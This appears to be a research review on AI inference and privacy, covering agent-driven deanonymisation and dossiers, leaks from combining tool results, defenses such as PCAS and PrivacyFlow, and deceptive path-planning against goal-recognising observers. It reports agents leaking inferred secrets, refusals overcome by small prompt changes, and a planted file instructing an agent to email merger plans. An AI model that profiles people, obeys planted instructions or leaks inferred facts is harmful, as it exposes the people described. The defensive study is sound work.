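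This experiment also tests redaction, because the researchers had deleted the direct identifiers. Its main weakness is that people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page may not have been careful about anonymity in their comments. A second test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves because they had no list of the right answers.

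In larger experiments, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to a pool of Hacker News accounts. They measured *recall*, the share of people whose accounts the system found, and *precision*, the share of its answers that were right. At 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 accounts in the pool and 55% with 89,000. An adaptation of the Netflix method found almost nobody at that precision.

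In these tests, every person had an account in the pool. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 1,000 people the system searches for have an account among the 89,000. At 55% recall, it would find 55 of them. In the original test, 55% recall and 90% precision meant about 61 wrong answers per 1,000 searches. If that rate stayed the same, the system would give 55 right answers and 61 wrong ones, for a precision of 47%.

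A system can match far more people when it has more text from each of them. The researchers split each Reddit user's comments into two sets, one from a general movie forum and one from smaller forums, and the system tried to match the sets using only opinions about movies. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one movie in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

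### What a phone gives away

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what AI models could infer from data that people routinely let apps read. They built an app that 465 people installed on their own phones. It collected contacts, calendar entries, the current location, 10 photos and, on iPhones, reminders. Two open models from Meta drew conclusions from this data, and a further step selected the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. The phone's owner then rated them.

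| Owner's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Some accurate inferences were very specific, such as an ADHD diagnosis and the name of the drug the owner was taking. Others were easier to get right. Many suburban homeowners would accept being described as having a "moderate to high income", and about a quarter of the inferences concerned "you or someone close to you", which gives the model several chances to be right. Radway and colleagues note that major data brokers achieved only 24.4% accuracy in an earlier study, but that study tested sex and age bracket together, so the two figures do not measure the same ability.

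A third of the models' errors concerned income, often because a model assumed that someone in a wealthy neighborhood was wealthy. In another case, a model inferred from photos that the owner had a connection to a horse, but the person in them was the owner's daughter.

Radway and colleagues cut each contact down to a name, an organization and a telephone area code before the models saw it. Owners still rated 62.3% of the inferences as accurate when the model's stated reasoning mentioned area codes, a higher share than for any other type of data. This suggests that coarse data can still be informative, although the stated reasoning may not reflect what produced an inference. Organization names were also revealing, because people use that field to record where they met someone, such as a dating app.

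### A dossier for a hundred dollars

An agent can also start with a name and search for other information about the person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built one that writes a dossier on a person from online sources that anyone can query. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, reports that it investigated about 140 consenting volunteers at roughly $100 each. The 89 who evaluated their dossiers rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and a typical volunteer thought the work would have taken a person 30 hours.

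In a direct comparison, three professional investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The investigators got 55% right and spent an average of $284 per case. The agent reached the same score for $16 and got 78% right for $70. Seven people are a small sample. The investigators also could not interview anyone or visit places, as they might in ordinary work.

Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the volunteer's sister's. However, a check of 20 dossiers found that only about 3% of the claims were false. These figures are consistent because the dossiers are long. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 independent claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one false claim.

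The agent inferred only some of what it reported. One volunteer was sure his address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent had deduced it, but the agent could use commercial databases, including services that search old leaks, so it may have found the address there. In other cases it clearly inferred facts, such as when it estimated someone's time zone from the timestamps on saved changes to their software. A redactor who deletes names but keeps these timestamps leaves a clue to the person's location.

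### A comment without its place name

Suppose someone posts this comment on Thursday, January 22, 2026: "I've finally settled in Auckland. The ferry to work is lovely now that it's hot, and we get Monday off for Anniversary Day. Any ideas for the long weekend?"

A redactor deletes the word "Auckland" and passes the rest to a model, along with the date. The location is still easy to infer:

| Remaining clue | Where it points |
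|---|---|
| Hot weather has arrived in January | The southern hemisphere |
| There is a holiday called Anniversary Day | New Zealand, whose provinces celebrate their founding on different dates |
| The holiday is on January 26 | The old province of Auckland (Wellington's was a week earlier) |
| The writer takes a ferry to work | Almost certainly the city of Auckland |

Deleting the name has removed almost none of the 12 bits that the city supplies.

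*Generalizing* replaces a detail with a broader category. If the redactor changes "Anniversary Day" to "a public holiday", the comment also fits Australia, which had a public holiday on the same Monday. Sydney, with about 5.6 million people, and Brisbane, with about 2.8 million, both have commuter ferries. Auckland has 1.8 million people. If every resident of the three cities is equally likely to have written the comment, the probability that the writer lives in Auckland falls to 18%.

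How much redaction harms the model's answer depends on what the writer asks for. It would not harm a grammar correction. But this writer wants ideas for the weekend, so the model needs to know the city that the redactor wants to hide. A model that rates Sydney as the most likely city may suggest a beach 2,000 kilometers away from the writer.

In the movie experiment, recall was 48.1% for the users with the most movies in common and 3.1% for those with only one, which gives some idea of how much privacy people could gain by revealing less. But people visit a movie forum to read opinions about movies, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the text that identifies people is also what makes online communities valuable.

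### Rewriting until a model guesses wrong

A person who redacts the Auckland comment may not know about New Zealand's holidays. A designer can instead use a language model to look for clues:

1. Ask the model to guess the hidden attribute and give its evidence.
2. Rewrite the passages it used as evidence.
3. Ask for a new guess, without showing it the original text.
4. Repeat until the guess is no better than one made without the text, or until further changes would make the text useless.

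For the Auckland comment, the first guess would probably rely on the holiday, and the next might rely on the ferry. After several rounds, the comment might be "I've settled in. My commute is pleasant, and I have a day off soon. Any ideas?" This version no longer reveals the city, but it leaves only a very general request.

Before stopping, the designer has to check the probability that the model gives to the right answer, as well as the model's first guess. After the first change, the model would wrongly guess Sydney, but Auckland would still have a probability of 18%. Someone chosen at random from the world's population has a 0.02% chance of living in Auckland, so the comment still makes Auckland about 800 times as likely.

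The method also protects only against readers that guess no better than the model used for testing. A later model may detect a clue that the test model missed, and nobody can rewrite text that has been published and copied.

Testing comments separately also misses weak clues that add up across comments, as they do across training documents. If each of 50 rewritten comments raises the odds of the right city over any other by a factor of only 1.2, and the clues are independent, together they raise the odds by a factor of about 9,100. The designer therefore has to test everything the model will be able to read about a person, including earlier conversations and search results.

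### Adding noise to words

Unlike rewriting, noise can come with a guarantee that does not depend on the reader's ability. In the simplest version, the redactor has a list of k possible cities. It keeps the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The published word can then change a reader's odds between any two cities by at most a factor of e^ε, the same kind of bound as in differential privacy. The table shows the cost for a list of 100 cities.

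| ε | Chance of keeping the true city | Largest change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 17% | 20 times |
| 5 | 60% | 148 times |
| 7 | 92% | 1,097 times |

At ε = 1, the real city is well hidden, but a model that relies on the reported city will give advice about the wrong place 97% of the time. At ε = 7, the advice is usually about the right place, but anyone who assumes the reported city is the real one will usually be correct too.

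A more refined version is more likely to choose similar words as replacements, so "ferry" might become "boat" but would rarely become "invoice". This preserves more of the meaning, but the privacy guarantee is strong only between similar words, so a reader may still be able to tell whether the original word was "Auckland" or "Oslo".

Adding noise to the city's name still leaves the ferry and the holiday as clues. To cover every clue, the redactor has to randomize all 29 words of the comment. At ε = 7 per word, the values add up to 203, which gives no protection in practice. If ε were small enough to protect the whole comment, hardly any of the original words would remain.

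Adding fresh noise to each mention also fails to protect a fact that is repeated many times. If someone mentions their city 1,000 times and the redactor randomizes each mention separately at ε = 1, the true city appears about 27 times and each of the others about 10 times, so the true one usually stands out. The redactor can prevent this by choosing a replacement once and using it every time.

People sometimes add noise themselves by posting false details. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) describes a trial in which one of the dossier agent's targets changed his birth year and hometown on social media and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper. The agent checked these details against other sources and wrote in its dossier that the target was deliberately obscuring his identity. The invented girlfriend increased the agent's spending by only 5%. One volunteer is very little evidence, but we would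 expect this result when true details elsewhere outnumber the false ones.

### Unable to infer or trained not to say

Training a model not to state private attributes, without redacting the text, changes its output but may not change what it infers. A model could refuse to state where the writer of the Auckland comment lives and still suggest weekend trips from Auckland.

To test whether the model has inferred a hidden attribute, the developer can request something that depends on the attribute without asking for it directly. One version of the comment could mention Anniversary Day and another Australia Day, and the developer could ask for a packing list for each. If the first list suits Auckland and the second suits Sydney, the model has inferred the location, whatever it says when asked directly.

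Refusals are also easier to undo than thorough redaction. iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* reports that the agents in Lermen and colleagues' experiments sometimes declined to identify people, but that small changes to the prompt overcame this every time. If redaction turns a comment from Auckland and a comment from Sydney into identical text, no model can tell them apart from the text alone, whatever its size, training or prompt.

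A refusal does preserve more usefulness, because the model can still use the location to give good advice. It may be enough for a developer who only wants to stop the model from telling a third party, but not for one who wants to prevent the model from treating people differently because of what it has inferred. Even so, in the survey that followed the dossier experiment, 42% of participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help.

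### Which inferences people accept

Redaction assumes that people want to hide the facts it removes. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, tested this with 18 regular users of ChatGPT. They built a tool that shows users what a model could infer from their past conversations and links each inference to the messages behind it. The participants evaluated 215 inferences about themselves.

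Participants reacted with curiosity more than distress, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, and others were right but participants did not want the system to have or use them. Their comfort also depended heavily on who had the inferences. Even those who were very concerned about privacy were generally comfortable with the chatbot's operator making them, but less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps having them.

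The phone study, which was much larger, also found that people dislike errors. Phone owners were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant, whose income the model had overestimated, worried about what a tax office or a burglar might do with that estimate. This is an argument against adding noise, since replacing someone's city with a random one may lead a model to infer something false about them.

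Seeing the inferences also made people more cautious. In the phone study, 52% of participants said they would change which permissions they gave apps, and their comfort with sharing photos fell the most. Some may have said what they thought privacy researchers wanted to hear, and the researchers did not check whether anyone's behavior changed.

Still, telling people to share less has limits, because they often do not know what a model can infer from a message. Monteiro and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. A model could infer something about her health, her position at work and her relationship with her manager. She stated none of these, but she could not make the request without giving clues to them.

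People also cannot control what others share about them. In the phone study, an inference about a family member's health could come from a calendar that the family member had never agreed to share. When a person does leave something out, the model cannot use it for any purpose. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study often wanted more selective control, such as correcting an inference or letting the chatbot use it while keeping it from advertisers. Redaction cannot provide this because it happens before anyone knows which inferences the model will make or who will receive them.

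### Inferred facts in law

Data protection law covers many inferred facts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to any information relating to an identifiable person, which is broad enough to include conclusions about them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules for sensitive data also cover data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a spouse's name that indicates someone's sexual orientation. California's privacy law explicitly covers inferences companies draw to build consumer profiles.

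The rules are harder to apply to a model that draws a new conclusion in every conversation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats inferred information as a separate state of data, which raises its own questions about accuracy, legal basis and how long to keep it. The Straits Times opinion article *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (2026) argues that the traditional approach focuses on data collection and that chatbots also need rules about inference.

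As AI makes it cheaper to identify people from redacted text, that text may also become subject to data protection law again. The EU regulation does not apply to anonymous data, and whether data is anonymous depends partly on how much money and time it would take to identify someone with available technology. A forum post that would have taken an investigator hours to trace could reasonably be considered anonymous. That is much harder to argue when an agent can trace many such posts for a few dollars each.

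## Controlling what an agent can combine across its tools

An agent can recover details redacted from one source by finding them in another. Many agents also have memory, because earlier results stay in their input or because they save notes for later sessions. A designer may be willing to let an agent read every source it uses but not want it to draw a particular conclusion from all of them together, or to pass that conclusion on.

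Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, illustrate the problem with calendar, location and email data. Suppose, for example, that an agent answers messages for an employee called Nora. Her manager asks when she could attend a new weekly meeting, and the agent consults three sources:

| Source | Why the agent needs it | What it contains |
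|---|---|---|
| Calendar | To find free times | Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings blocked, with no description |
| Phone location | To allow for travel | On those mornings, a building with a gym, an accountant and a dialysis clinic |
| Email | To check what the manager has written about the meeting | Also a promise from Nora's sister to leave bananas and oranges out of a fruit salad |

Dialysis usually takes about four hours, three times a week, and many people on it have to limit potassium, which is plentiful in bananas and oranges. Suppose the odds that an employee is on dialysis start at 1 to 2,000, and that the calendar multiplies them by 40, the location by 50 and the email by 10. No source alone raises the probability above 2.5%. The calendar and location together raise it to 50%, and all three to 91%.

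### Why permission for each tool is not enough

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent needs separate permission to read a record, send it to an outside service, share a draft with another agent and deliver the result. Nora's agent has permission to read all three sources, and its task requires all three, so removing unneeded permissions would change nothing. Each check covers one source or one action. No single source reveals the dialysis, so these checks don't stop the agent from inferring it by combining the sources.

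Tallam (2026), who works for an AI vendor, calls this problem aggregation inference in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Tallam stresses that it needs no attacker and would remain even if malicious text could not trick agents. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and list limits on aggregation among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

Database defenses against aggregation rely on structure that free text lacks. A database can refuse questions about small groups, but that rule would block nearly every question a personal assistant handles, because those questions are about one person. A database can add noise to a count, but noise in an appointment date would send Nora to the clinic on the wrong day. A database can also log its answers and calculate whether the next one, combined with earlier ones, would expose a secret, as a tracker's sums do. Nobody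 has a formula for doing this with emails, because it takes medical knowledge to connect a fruit salad to kidneys.

### How often agents disclose the combination

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, built 1,000 artificial cases like Nora's. Each has a harmless request I, a set of tool results and a sensitive conclusion S that the request does not call for, such that

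(I, {o}) ⊬ S for every single result o, but (I, M) ⊢ S for some set M of two or more results.

Here ⊢ means that language models judge the evidence to strongly support S. In one example, an agent prepares an expense report using the user's bank statement, calendar, contact list and search history. A restaurant charge matches a lunch with a competitor's recruiter, and the user has searched for "non-compete validity". The agent mentions the apparent job hunt in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

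In the current version of the test, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of them. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five. Because the researchers designed every case to contain a secret, these figures do not estimate how often agents disclose secrets in ordinary use.

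Instructions to protect privacy reduced disclosure only somewhat. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, four of the models disclosed the conclusion in 81.4% of their answers, and the best of three privacy instructions lowered this to 69.8%. On a separate set of 500 cases, extra training lowered one model's rate from 78.4% to 64.8%. In 440 of 4,000 runs with reasoning turned on, the conclusion appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer.

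### Giving the agent only what the task needs

One way to prevent the inference itself is to filter the data before the agent reads it. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, AirGapAgent, that does this for conversational agents that deal with third parties. Before that contact begins, a filter checks each item of the user's data against the agent's task and passes on only what the task requires.

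For Nora, a good filter would pass on only a list of free times, a travel time in minutes and the manager's messages. The agent would never receive the address or the sister's email, so it could not combine them with the calendar. However, the filter has to read everything, so it could infer the dialysis itself. It also has to predict what the agent will need. If the manager adds that lunch will follow the meeting, Nora's diet becomes relevant.

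Removing whole tools is unlikely to be enough. When Qiao and colleagues removed every tool that a task did not need and retested two models, the disclosure rate was 85.5%, compared with 85.9% with those tools available. They had built the cases so that each necessary tool result contained both something the task required and a piece of the secret. A filter for such cases has to change the contents of each result, as Nora's does when it replaces an address with a travel time.

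Designers can also divide the work among separate components. CaMeL, another system that Staab and colleagues discuss, protects an agent's sequence of actions from instructions hidden in the data it reads. It also restricts where data may go. Protection from hidden instructions would not help Nora, because nobody has tampered with her data.

Separate memories address Nora's problem more directly. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, which lets one agent serve several people through different messaging channels. Because the agent's memory is shared, health details from a private conversation can surface when a manager asks about scheduling. The researchers replaced the single agent with four, for the user, the manager, project colleagues and clients, each with its own memory. There were 12 possible ways for one agent to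 question another, and the researchers allowed only 4. With this arrangement, the manager's agent could not open Nora's email. Her personal agent could still read everything and infer the dialysis, but the conclusion could reach the manager only through that agent's replies, which are easier to check than a shared memory.

### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* labels data by sensitivity and enforces rules on where it, and anything computed from it, may go. A system called Fides applies it to agents. Each tool result enters with a label, the software compares the label on an outgoing message with what the recipient may see, and it then sends or blocks the message. In the simplest scheme, with levels from public to top secret,

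label of a result = highest label among the inputs that influenced it.

This rule prevents a summary of a secret file from becoming public, but it does not detect aggregation. If the labels on Nora's calendar, location and email all permit the manager to see them, the label on any conclusion drawn from the three does too, including the conclusion about dialysis. The scheme can catch the combination only if at least one piece was already restricted.

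Suppose Nora therefore labels all three sources "Nora only". Once the agent has read them, every message it writes gets the same label, so the software blocks "Tuesday at 10 would work" along with any mention of dialysis. This happens because the label depends on what the agent has read, even when the message reveals almost none of it.

This restriction can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Palumbo and colleagues reimplemented Fides's label policy, agents completed 33.2% of their tasks, compared with 62.5% under the researchers' own method and 83.7% with neither. Fides's developers might have tuned the policy better, but we would expect this kind of loss when labels accumulate and nothing removes them.

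To get useful work from the agent, a designer has to let some component lower a label, for example to release one meeting time chosen from ten. That reply contains at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which is too little to describe Nora's medical history. But if the manager asks every week, the replies will gradually reveal which mornings the agent never offers.

### Tracking which sources fed a result

Palumbo and colleagues' own system, PCAS (renamed FORGE in a later version), keeps a record of how each message came about:

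1. It adds every message, tool call and tool result to a graph, with arrows from whatever influenced it.
2. When the agent proposes an action, PCAS follows the arrows backward to collect everything the action depends on.
3. It checks the action and its history against written rules.
4. It either allows the action or blocks it and returns an explanation, so that the agent can try something else.

These rules can apply to specific combinations of data, which a single scale of labels can't do. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if it depends on both an untrusted file and sensitive data. The researchers tested it with a file containing false instructions to send secret merger plans to an "auditor". An agent that had only a written warning against leaks sent the plans in all five trials. With the rule in place, it sent them in none, and it still completed the legitimate task of emailing a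 report to a colleague in all five.

A rule for Nora could block any message to her manager that depends on her calendar, location and email together. But PCAS treats everything a model writes as dependent on everything it has already read, so once the agent had opened all three sources, the rule would also block a reply like "Tuesday at 10 would work". Someone would have to think of this combination in advance, and an agent with 20 sources has 1,140 possible groups of three, most of them harmless.

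PCAS's best-known result is an increase in policy compliance from 48% to 93%. It comes from six customer-service tasks that the researchers chose to provoke particular violations, such as canceling a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept. Three models attempted each task five times with PCAS and five times with the policy written in the prompt, for 90 attempts under each condition. The percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded. No attempt with PCAS broke a rule, but six failed because of other mistakes, such as leaving a passenger off a booking. This is good evidence that software enforces a clear rule more reliably than a prompt does, but little evidence about aggregation, because none of the tasks required an agent to withhold something it could infer.

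*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a refinement that assigns probabilities to the starting facts and carries them through a similar graph. A rule could then treat a 91% chance of revealing dialysis differently from a 2% chance. Someone would still need to specify how the three sources bear on dialysis.

Rules can also depend on what a message contains. In the OpenClaw demonstration, the manager's agent asked whether the user, Alex, was free that week. The personal agent's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments, a dinner with his parents and stress over a failed pitch. A language model checked whether the draft gave reasons for his unavailability, and PCAS blocked it. The agent then wrote a second draft using only the first draft and an instruction to remove all reasons, so it could not add anything new from the private records. The manager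 learned that Alex was unavailable on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday evening, and that he was free on Friday afternoon.

This would hide Nora's address and her sister's email without blocking a useful answer. But "Nora is unavailable on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings" contains no reason, so it would pass the check even though it reveals the whole pattern. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can miss a cleverly worded reason, so this kind of rule lacks the guarantee their other rules have.

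### Simulating what the recipient could infer

PrivacyFlow addresses the remaining pattern by considering what the recipient already knows. It first rates the sensitivity of the data that the user's request requires. A planning model then lists each piece of data, where it came from, who would receive it and what each recipient probably knows. Another model combines the planned message with that knowledge and looks for new sensitive conclusions. After a check against social norms, PrivacyFlow carries out the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

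If Nora's manager has noticed that she avoids bananas at company lunches, the three blocked mornings would raise the probability that she is on dialysis to about 17%. A good simulation would therefore offer only "Tuesday at 10". To do this, it would have to work out that the mornings suggest dialysis, so PrivacyFlow can stop the agent from disclosing the condition but not from knowing about it.

Staab and colleagues tested six models on 986 sequences of about six office tasks each. Language-model judges looked for disclosures to anyone without authorization and scored how well the agent did its work. The table shows results for three of the models, before and after adding PrivacyFlow.

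| Model | Tasks without a leak | Sequences without a leak | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% → 95.0% | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% → 95.1% | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% → 94.0% | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 |

Small risks add up over a sequence of tasks. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each task without a leak, its chance of completing six without a leak is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which is close to the measured result. At that rate, an assistant that handles thousands of messages a year would leak many times.

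PrivacyFlow took 3.9 times as long on Gemini 3.8 Flash. It can avoid some errors by asking the user, but GPT-5.4 asked in 89.4% of tasks, which leaves the user with much of the work. In a sample of 200 failures, half occurred because the plan included more detail than the task needed, and 11.5% involved a detail that became revealing in the recipient's context. The software doesn't force the agent to follow the approved plan, so PrivacyFlow lacks the kind of guarantee that PCAS's strict rules provide.

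### When withholding gives the secret away

Suppose Nora's agent usually explains her absences but tells her manager that it can't discuss Monday morning. If it refuses for every medical appointment and for only 5% of other absences, a refusal multiplies the odds of a medical reason by 20. The agent can avoid this by never giving reasons, whether Nora is at the clinic or playing tennis, so that a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1. The OpenClaw rule does this by removing every reason, including the dinner with Alex's parents.

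Replacing a detail with a vaguer one can also reveal the original. In one of PrivacyFlow's failures, an agent used the phrase "medical hardship" in a message to a hospital that was owed money, and the hospital could look up the specifics in its own records. PrivacyFlow is therefore supposed to leave an item out when a general category or a blanked-out field would be revealing.

An agent with a long memory faces the same problem when someone asks what it has stored. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes checking that each statement about a user is supported by evidence, up to date and permitted before the agent makes it. If the agent withholds something, the reply it gives instead must not reveal protected details either. One solution is to give an unauthorized questioner the same reply whether the record is hidden or doesn't exist. In a set of 24 hand-written cases, the rules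 blocked all 19 unsafe statements and allowed the five legitimate ones, but He and Yu did not test them on a language model.

The agent's activity can also reveal what its messages leave out. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You* (2026) treats the log of an agent's legitimate tool calls as evidence about its user, even for someone who never sees the conversation. If Nora's agent requests directions to the same building three mornings a week, anyone who can read the log has two of the three clues. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) notes that agents often disclose too much in support tickets, notifications and shared notes, and a designer who checks only outgoing email would miss these disclosures.

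### When several agents each hold a piece

Suppose that Nora's employer uses one agent for calendars, another for building access and a third for catering requests. None of them has enough information to infer her condition, but someone who questions all three might be able to infer it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this kind of attack in 119 scenarios, some with a harmful goal and some with a harmless one. In one scenario, separate agents hold customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Combining their records shows that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

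The researchers gave the attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, a correct plan for combining the tables, so the tests measured how well the agents resist someone who already knows what to ask. They compared three main defenses. An agent could reason about each question alone, try to infer what the questioner wanted, or vote with the other agents after seeing the questions and answers so far. In the vote, one objection blocked an answer.

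| Defense | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 31–39% for Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64–76% |
| Inferring the questioner's goal | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Voting together | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Voting, in which any agent can block an answer, interfered with harmless tasks less than having each agent guess the questioner's goal, even though it might be expected to cause more false alarms. If three agents each objected independently to 10% of harmless questions, together they would block 27%. The shared history may explain the lower interference, because an agent that can see what the others have already revealed has less need to guess.

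That history also needs protection, because it gathers the answers that reveal Nora's condition in one place. The agents have to share those answers to notice that someone is working out her condition. The defense also depends on linking questions to the person asking them. If one colleague asks about Nora's calendar and another asks about her building access, each colleague's history may look harmless, but the two can combine their answers afterward.

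## Concealing a person's goal from an AI that watches their actions

An AI system may work out what a person wants by watching what they do, even if it has never read their calendar or email. Inferring an agent's goal from some of its actions is called *goal recognition*. The goal is the hidden fact, and each action is a partial observation. People have to act to reach their goal, so they can't hide every action, but they can choose actions that would suit other goals equally well.

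### How an observer infers a destination

Suppose Iris walks from a station to a clinic four blocks north and two west. An AI system watching through street cameras assigns equal probability to two destinations, the clinic and a library four blocks north and two east of the station. The streets form a grid, so the shortest walk to either is six blocks.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, infer goals by comparing costs. For each possible goal G and the observed actions O, a planning program calculates

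Δ = cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes O − cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not.

The probability of the observed actions, given the goal, is then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)),

and Bayes's rule gives the posterior. The constant β sets how strongly the observer expects people to prefer cheap plans. We will use β = 1.

Iris can reach the clinic in six blocks whether she starts by walking west or north. For the clinic, a first block west therefore has a Δ of 0 and a probability of 0.5. If she were going to the library, starting west would make her walk eight blocks instead of six, so Δ is 2 and the probability is 0.12. If she starts west, the posterior for the clinic is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), or 81%.

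| Blocks walked | Clinic, if she goes west first | Clinic, if she goes north first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 50% |
| 2 | 97% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 50% |
| 4 | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 81% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% |

Both routes are as short as possible, but one reveals her goal after two blocks and the other after five or six. The probability stops at 97% because the model allows for a very roundabout walk to the library.

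An earlier version of the method ruled out any goal for which the observed actions were inefficient, so one pointless detour could eliminate every candidate. The cost model only assigns such goals a lower probability. Ramírez and Geffner tested the cost model on an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With exact costs, the right word was always among those ranked most likely. On average, six words tied for most likely when the observer saw 10% of the actions, and 1.13 when it saw them all.

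### Staying where routes overlap

Iris's walk north is an example of a method that Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, study. They call a step deceptive if the observer does not consider the real goal more likely than every alternative. They also use a simpler cost model in which the probabilities depend only on where a person is, whatever route they took to get there. It implies that near the real goal, no route can be deceptive. The radius of this area is at least

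(distance between the goals + distance from start to real goal − distance from start to decoy) / 2,

using whichever decoy gives the smallest result. For Iris, it is (4 + 6 − 6) / 2 = 2 blocks. If the library were directly beyond the clinic, so that the shortest way there passed the clinic's door, the radius would be zero and she could hide her destination until she went in.

Iris can hide her destination without walking farther because the shortest routes to both buildings overlap for four blocks. Hiding a destination usually requires a longer route. Masters and Sardina compared strategies on 50 problems set on video game maps, each with four possible destinations. The last two columns of the table show how many routes were deceptive partway to the area where deception becomes impossible.

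| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive halfway there | Deceptive 99% of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortest route | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Go to a decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Head for the last point where deception is possible | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Take the cheapest route that is deceptive throughout | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Going to a decoy first made routes 74% longer. It is also less convincing than it looks in the table. If Iris went to the library first, the algorithm would keep rating the library as her more likely destination until she was halfway from there to the clinic, but a person would become suspicious as soon as she walked past the library's door. The shortest fully deceptive routes were only 15% longer than the shortest routes overall. Finding them took thousands of times as much computation, though a planner could do most of that work once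 for each map and reuse it.

These results assume an observer that does not expect deception and sees the person only once.

### Leaving several goals possible to the end

If the cameras record everything, Iris's arrival reveals her destination. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) consider an observer that sees only part of each action. Their planner searches for a plan that achieves the real goal and whose complete record of observations is also consistent with at least k − 1 decoy goals.

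Suppose the cameras can tell whether Iris moves north or sideways, but cannot tell east from west. Any shortest walk to the clinic then produces a record of four moves north and two sideways, which fits the library equally well. She needs two more sideways moves to make the record also fit a gym four blocks north and four east. She can walk one block past the clinic and come back, which lengthens her walk from six blocks to eight.

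In one of the paper's examples, an agent rearranging blocks needs six actions to reach its goal, but 12 to keep the record of its actions consistent with three possible goals. The researchers also demonstrated the method with a cooking robot. The robot concealed which ingredient it was adding by asking a person to stir, then picking up an unlabeled container while the person was distracted.

Some goals can be more likely than others even when a record fits them all. An eight-block record matches the shortest route to the gym but is two blocks longer than the shortest route to the clinic, so an observer that expects people to walk efficiently would guess the gym. That suits Iris, unless the observer knows how she plans her routes. Kulkarni and colleagues assume the observer doesn't know this, and suggest adding randomness to the planning if it might.

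### Learning to behave ambiguously

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and its reward function defines its goal. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, start with estimates of how good each action is for the real goal and for several decoys. They use these in two policies:

- **Ambiguity.** The agent considers only actions that bring it closer to the real goal, and picks the one that leaves an observer most uncertain. It ignores decoys that no longer make sense.
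- **Irrationality.** The agent gives extra weight to actions that make little sense for any of the goals.

An ambiguous agent in Iris's place would walk north for four blocks. An irrational one might begin by walking south.

The researchers tested these policies in path planning and in the game Pac-Man. When the agent was honest, the observer assigned the real goal a probability that was on average 24 percentage points higher than that of the most likely decoy. The ambiguity policy reduced this gap to 16 points. Two versions of the irrationality policy reduced it to 13 points and about 1 point, but the more erratic version sometimes took a path more than four times as long as the honest agent's.

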